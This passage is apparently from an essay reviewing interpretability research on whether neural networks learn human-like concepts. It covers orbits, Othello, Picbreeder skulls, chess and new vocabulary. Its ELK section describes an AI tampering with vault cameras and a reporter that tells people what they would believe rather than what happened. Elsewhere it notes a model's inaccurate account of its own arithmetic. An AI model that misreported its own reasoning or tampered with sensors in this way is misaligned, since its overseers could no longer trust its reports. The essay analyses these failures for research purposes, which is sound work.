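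Vafa and colleagues found evidence of what such networks learn instead by studying Othello. They fine-tuned a network to output the board. It often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were frequently the same as on the real one. Networks trained to give boards arbitrary labels were also more likely to confuse two boards that allowed the same moves. The networks apparently keep just enough of the board to predict the next move, which is all that the training loss rewards.

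Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbit network's failure had more specific causes. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. The tokens' embeddings start out random, so at first those of neighbouring positions are no more alike than those of distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe for position had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud in the embeddings. A network can hardly work out a force that depends on distance if it doesn't represent distances accurately.

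Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates, adding noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to cope with small errors. The remaining difference came from how many past positions a network could use. These are the R² values for linear probes:

| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

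Two positions are enough for a network that can calculate the force. In units where G times the sun's mass is 1, and with a short time step Δt, the planet's next position is approximately

2r(now) − r(before) − Δt² r(now)/|r(now)|³.

Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 units of time ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). Without gravity, it would move in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199) over the next 0.2 units. Gravity takes 0.04 off the first coordinate, which puts the planet back on the circle at (0.980, 0.199). A network given 100 past positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. This gave better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so minimizing the loss did not favor the Newtonian method.

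If the original network also worked like this, it lacked Newton's concept but had something close to Kepler's, and both are human concepts. The reply doesn't establish that the original network worked this way, because Liu and colleagues trained different networks on a simpler version of the problem. Their evidence also comes from probes, which show that the networks encode forces or ellipses but not that they use them. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes a case in which researchers did intervene on a network. A transformer trained on data from harmonic oscillators, such as a weight on a spring, represented the matrix exponential, a standard mathematical tool for this kind of motion. When the researchers altered that part of its activations, its predictions moved in the direction the formula implied.

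### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network may have the right information but organise it badly. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) calls a representation fractured if the network uses separate mechanisms for what should be one concept, and entangled if changing one thing also disturbs others that should be independent. The paper's fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce both faults.

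Kumar and colleagues compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives the position of one pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program produced the next generation by making random changes to the parents' networks, including new neurons and connections. For the second network, Kumar and colleagues kept the first one's architecture but started from new random weights, then used gradient descent to make the output match the skull.

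Because the inputs are positions, each neuron's activations also form a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's neurons formed a disorderly patchwork, and the skull didn't become symmetric until the output layer.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and watched the picture change. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning.

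Two networks can draw the same picture but compute it differently. In a simplified example, two networks draw the same face, but one has a single weight of 0.3 that sets the size of both eyes, while the other has a separate weight of 0.3 for each eye. Raising the first network's weight to 0.4 enlarges both eyes, but raising one of the second network's weights to 0.4 enlarges only one eye. The second network is fractured because it sets the size of each eye separately. If the weight that was raised also affects the jaw, the second network is entangled too.

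Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network only looked disorderly because its features were spread across neurons, as in the film-review network whose neurons held sums and differences. They recombined the activations with principal component analysis and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked fractured, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways. They found the same contrast with two other Picbreeder images.

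However, people contributed to the evolved network's tidiness. Visitors kept choosing pictures that interested them, so a network whose random changes produced recognisable variations was more likely to leave descendants. Gradient descent trained its network to copy one picture, with no reward for making variations on it possible. The experiment is good evidence that identical outputs can come from very different representations, but much weaker evidence about a model trained on millions of faces, because a shared mechanism for symmetry would reduce the loss on many of those faces.

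Kumar and colleagues present the skull as an analogy for large models and leave open how far it applies. They draw one hint from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Asked three times for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it always answered 9, but for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese it answered 10 all three times. They infer that it used different mechanisms for stationery and for birds. But six answers are very little evidence, and the error could have arisen after a shared mechanism had found the right total. Kumar and colleagues accept that larger models may not make such mistakes, but argue that the fracture could remain, as it does in the perfectly drawn skull, so behaviour alone cannot refute the hypothesis.

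Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, has a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. This feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to work out when a measurement would end, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is some evidence that the model uses a single mechanism for at least this part of addition in very different contexts.

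Anthropic also found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, which suggests that reuse can increase with scale. Fracture may still be common in subjects with little training data, where Kumar and colleagues expect it to do the most harm.

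## Translating between a model's concepts and human ones

A network's features may carry information that people want, such as whether a plan is safe, even if those features differ from human concepts. Getting that information requires translating between the two. *ARC's first technical report*, an announcement from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

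### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI system operates the sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. The system's predictor receives the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of this predicted footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose footage has the best predicted rating.

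Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. Such a sequence might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the footage still looks normal. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering, so its activations should contain the information that something is wrong. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of extracting such information.

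An obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the answers in simple cases where they are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, this reporter finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
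- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage, and gives that as its answer.

In the simple cases, people's beliefs are true, so both reporters match every label and have the same loss. But if a thief leaves a perfect fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

Mistaken labels make the problem worse because they lead training to favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and a good fake fools them in ten. Each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 0.99, so its loss is 0.01 when the label agrees with it and −ln 0.01 = 4.61 when the label disagrees. The direct translator disagrees with the ten mistaken labels, so its average loss is 0.056. The simulator agrees with every label, so its average loss is 0.010. Even without such mistakes, Christiano and colleagues do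 not claim to know which reporter gradient descent would find. They want a method that works in the worst case, so the mere possibility of the simulator is a problem.

One strategy in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses two imagined worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it. The human simulator must give the same answers in both, so the strategy is to reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward by varying its answers with some irrelevant hidden detail, such as the voltage on a wire.

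In experiments, language models have behaved somewhat like the human simulator. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 was the one a person would give, and researchers could tell it was wrong only because they had traced the computation. Reading activations directly avoids relying on the model's own account but doesn't remove the ambiguity. To train their probes, Marks and Tegmark needed statements they already knew to be true or false, and the 2026 technique for describing neurons' contributions in words may miss anything that words don't fit.

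### Detecting a missing concept

Even an honest reporter might need a concept that people do not have. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect such gaps. Its example is someone who thinks the Earth is flat and describes positions by their distances from the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other, but a diver can get closer to both. Depth is a "frustrating" concept because it disturbs the expected relation between two concepts the person already has.

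The test compares three directions in a network's activations. Two belong to known concepts, which a concept bottleneck model has learned from human labels. The third comes from a sparse autoencoder, which received no labels. The researchers calculate a similarity between −1 and 1 for each pair of directions, giving more weight to differences that affect another network's predictions on the task. The three directions are frustrated if

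sign(Z₁₂) ≠ sign(S₁S₂),

where Z₁₂ is the similarity between the known concepts, and S₁ and S₂ are their similarities to the unlabelled direction. For the distances from the poles, Z₁₂ might be −0.5, while S₁ and S₂, their similarities to depth, might be −0.5 and −0.4. The product S₁S₂ is then +0.2, which has the opposite sign to Z₁₂. Its size, 0.2, measures how strong the frustration is.

In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, frustration was higher on the round one. Unweighted similarities did not distinguish the two. Parisini and colleagues then tried the test on 28,000 news headlines, some sarcastic. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but strong feeling accompanies both. When the researchers added intensity of feeling to the labelled concepts, the frustration between positive and negative sentiment fell. Adding the birds' wing pattern also reduced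 frustration in a task of telling gulls from terns.

The evidence from these two real tasks is weak. Both p-values were 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and came from ten training runs with overlapping data. The researchers also knew in advance which concept they had left out, so they have yet to show that the test can find one nobody had thought of. Frustration indicates where people's expectations may be incomplete, but it is not a logical contradiction, since three quantities can be correlated in this way.

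### New words for machine concepts

If people found such a concept, they would need a way to refer to it. Hewitt and colleagues proposed coining new words for this and tested a simple method on Gemma 2B, a small language model. They added one word to the model's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.

Each training example has a prompt containing the new word, a preferred response and a rejected one. Let c be the change in the logarithm of the preferred response's probability since training began, and r the same for the rejected response. The loss is

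L = −ln σ(0.2(c − r)) − ln σ(0.2c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The first term falls as the gap between the responses widens, even if both become less likely. With c = −2 and r = −10, it falls from 0.69 to 0.18, the same as with c = 2 and r = −6. The second term differs between these cases, bringing the total loss to 1.10 in the first and 0.70 in the second. Hewitt and colleagues added it because, in early trials without it, both responses became less likely and the model's text degenerated.

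One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. The unmodified model never met these limits on the test prompts, but it met them much more often with the new word. Its tiramisu recipe reached the required length partly by adding advice on what to do about too much or too little mascarpone. Another new word stood for diversity. When asked to pick a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so 100 tries had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target, while uniform guessing has a 69% chance after ten tries. The new word made Gemma's choices far more varied and greatly improved its chances of picking the target.

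The words for length and diversity convey human concepts to the model. In a third experiment, the concept came from the model. Gemma rated several of its own responses to each of 50 prompts, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-rated responses. When prompts used this word to request "extremely" good responses, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they requested "extremely not" good ones. In the paper's example, the second request produced a refusal, and refusals were often the responses that Gemma rated lowest. This is useful to know, but ordinary English can express it. All three experiments began with an idea that people had chosen, so none of them provides a word for a concept that only machines have.

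The evidence is mixed on whether larger models share more of our concepts. Some very large vision models rely on shape about as much as people do, but Mahner and colleagues found no more universal dimensions in larger models than in smaller ones. Some people expect growing overlap to remove the need for new words, but Hewitt and colleagues argue that adversarial examples will probably persist and that machines that outperform people are likely to widen the gap between their concepts and ours.

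Another objection is that existing words are enough, because a long description can always replace a new word. Hewitt and colleagues mostly accept this, but answer that a short word is far more useful. Someone without the word "house" would have to repeat a description every time, and could not form the word "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it does not support the stronger claim in the paper's title, that we "can't" understand AI with our existing vocabulary.

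### Human concepts in chess programs

Chess allows a fuller test, because programs play far better than people and people can check a program's move by playing out what follows. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* looked first for concepts that people already have. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the components of a conventional chess engine's scoring formula, along with 116 concepts they had programmed. The probes could predict many of these concepts after about 32,000 of the million training steps. When the researchers predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from piece counts alone, the weights were close to the piece values beginners learn.

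AlphaZero's internal representations matched human concepts only in part. Probes for the conventional engine's measure of threats became more accurate as AlphaZero improved, then less accurate as it improved further. For most concepts, accuracy rose through the early layers, then levelled off or fell. A separate analysis found patterns in the later layers, most of which remain unexplained. Those layers may be used to select a move or to compute features that were not on the researchers' list.

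In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a steeper decline in a different program, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They probed for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre. The probes' accuracy reached about 85% in early layers and fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. The researchers describe the later layers as increasingly "alien", but layers close to the output may have discarded information that is no longer needed to choose a move.

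They also tested Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start in random places along the back row, so memorised openings are no help. Experts labelled 240 positions from such games. Lomasov and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 10–20%, but their detailed results show falls of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, averaging 7.6. Accuracy fell least for control of the centre. They conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns. The probes may explain part of the fall, because they were trained only on standard positions and so may have picked up patterns that merely accompany a concept in ordinary games, like the orange of the basketballs. Probes trained on Chess960 alone often did even worse, though they had few examples.

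### Extracting concepts that human games lack

The journal version of the paper with the two overlapping circles looks for concepts outside the overlap. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used both AlphaZero's network and its search, which explores possible continuations from a position. Their method has five steps:

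1. Choose positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, one somewhat stronger than the other, prefer different moves. This favours ideas that the program learned late.
2. For each position, take the continuation that the search prefers and several that it rates lower.
3. Find a list of weights v that gives the preferred continuation the higher score at every move, so that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the better and worse continuations. Keep the total size of the weights as small as possible, so that v uses few neurons. (For a concept that the program avoids, reverse the inequality.)
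4. Discard any concept that does not help an earlier version of AlphaZero to learn.
5. Discard any concept that human games represent as well as AlphaZero's games do.

A list of zeros would satisfy the inequality in step 3, so a working version has to rule it out, for example by requiring a minimum gap between the scores. Suppose the minimum gap is 1 and the network has three neurons. If z⁺ − z⁻ is (0.7, −0.1, 0.1) at one move and (0.5, 0.2, −0.2) at the next, the smallest solution is v = (2, 0, 0), which gives gaps of 1.4 and 1 and represents the concept as a direction along the first neuron.

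For step 4, the researchers chose a student version that picked AlphaZero's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

Step 5 compares AlphaZero's activations for 17,184 positions from its own games with its activations for the same number of positions from human games. In one late layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The researchers kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than those from human games, no matter how many directions were used. This removed another 27.1% and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

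A concept therefore counts as "new" if it is poorly represented in a sample of human games. People may still know it, since a player can understand an idea but rarely have a chance to use it. The candidate concepts also came from AlphaZero's own games, which may have biased the comparison towards calling them new.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Retraining vision models on human judgments brings the models closer to people. Schut and colleagues tried the reverse in a 2023 preprint, using AlphaZero's concepts to teach four chess players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik was also an author of the earlier AlphaZero study. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. An answer counted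 as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Everyone improved, and the overall score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply at least 0.3. Even with the larger error, the gain is more than two standard errors above zero.

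The players may have scored better without learning the particular concepts. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. The players may also have learned only that these puzzles reward strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely to affect top players, who look for such moves anyway. A comparison group of players who studied random AlphaZero positions would have tested this, but the researchers made that comparison only for the student networks. They present the study as a proof of concept.

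One of the concepts shows how hard these ideas are to put into words. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to that square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero prepared to push a pawn from in front of its own king, a plan the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards. Even so, Schut and colleagues admit it is not immediately clear what the examples have in common.

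Teaching failed in other cases. One concept was to value space and active pieces above winning back a lost pawn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the teaching, but missed its move in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that some of these differences between AlphaZero and human players come from the training objective. AlphaZero's loss has no penalty for winning slowly, and the program learned by playing against an opponent as strong as itself. People get tired, run short of time and face opponents who make mistakes, so they often choose a safer or quicker move.

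The successes are evidence that AlphaZero had some concepts that were new to some of the best players in the world but that those players could learn. People had learned to recognise an image classifier's high-low frequency detectors in much the same way, from a few examples. But the method favoured concepts that people could learn, because it kept only those that a weaker network could learn from examples, and then taught them to players unusually well placed to understand them. It cannot show how many of AlphaZero's other concepts people could learn. The players could also check what they were taught by playing out the consequences of a move, whereas the owner of the diamond has only the camera to check with.
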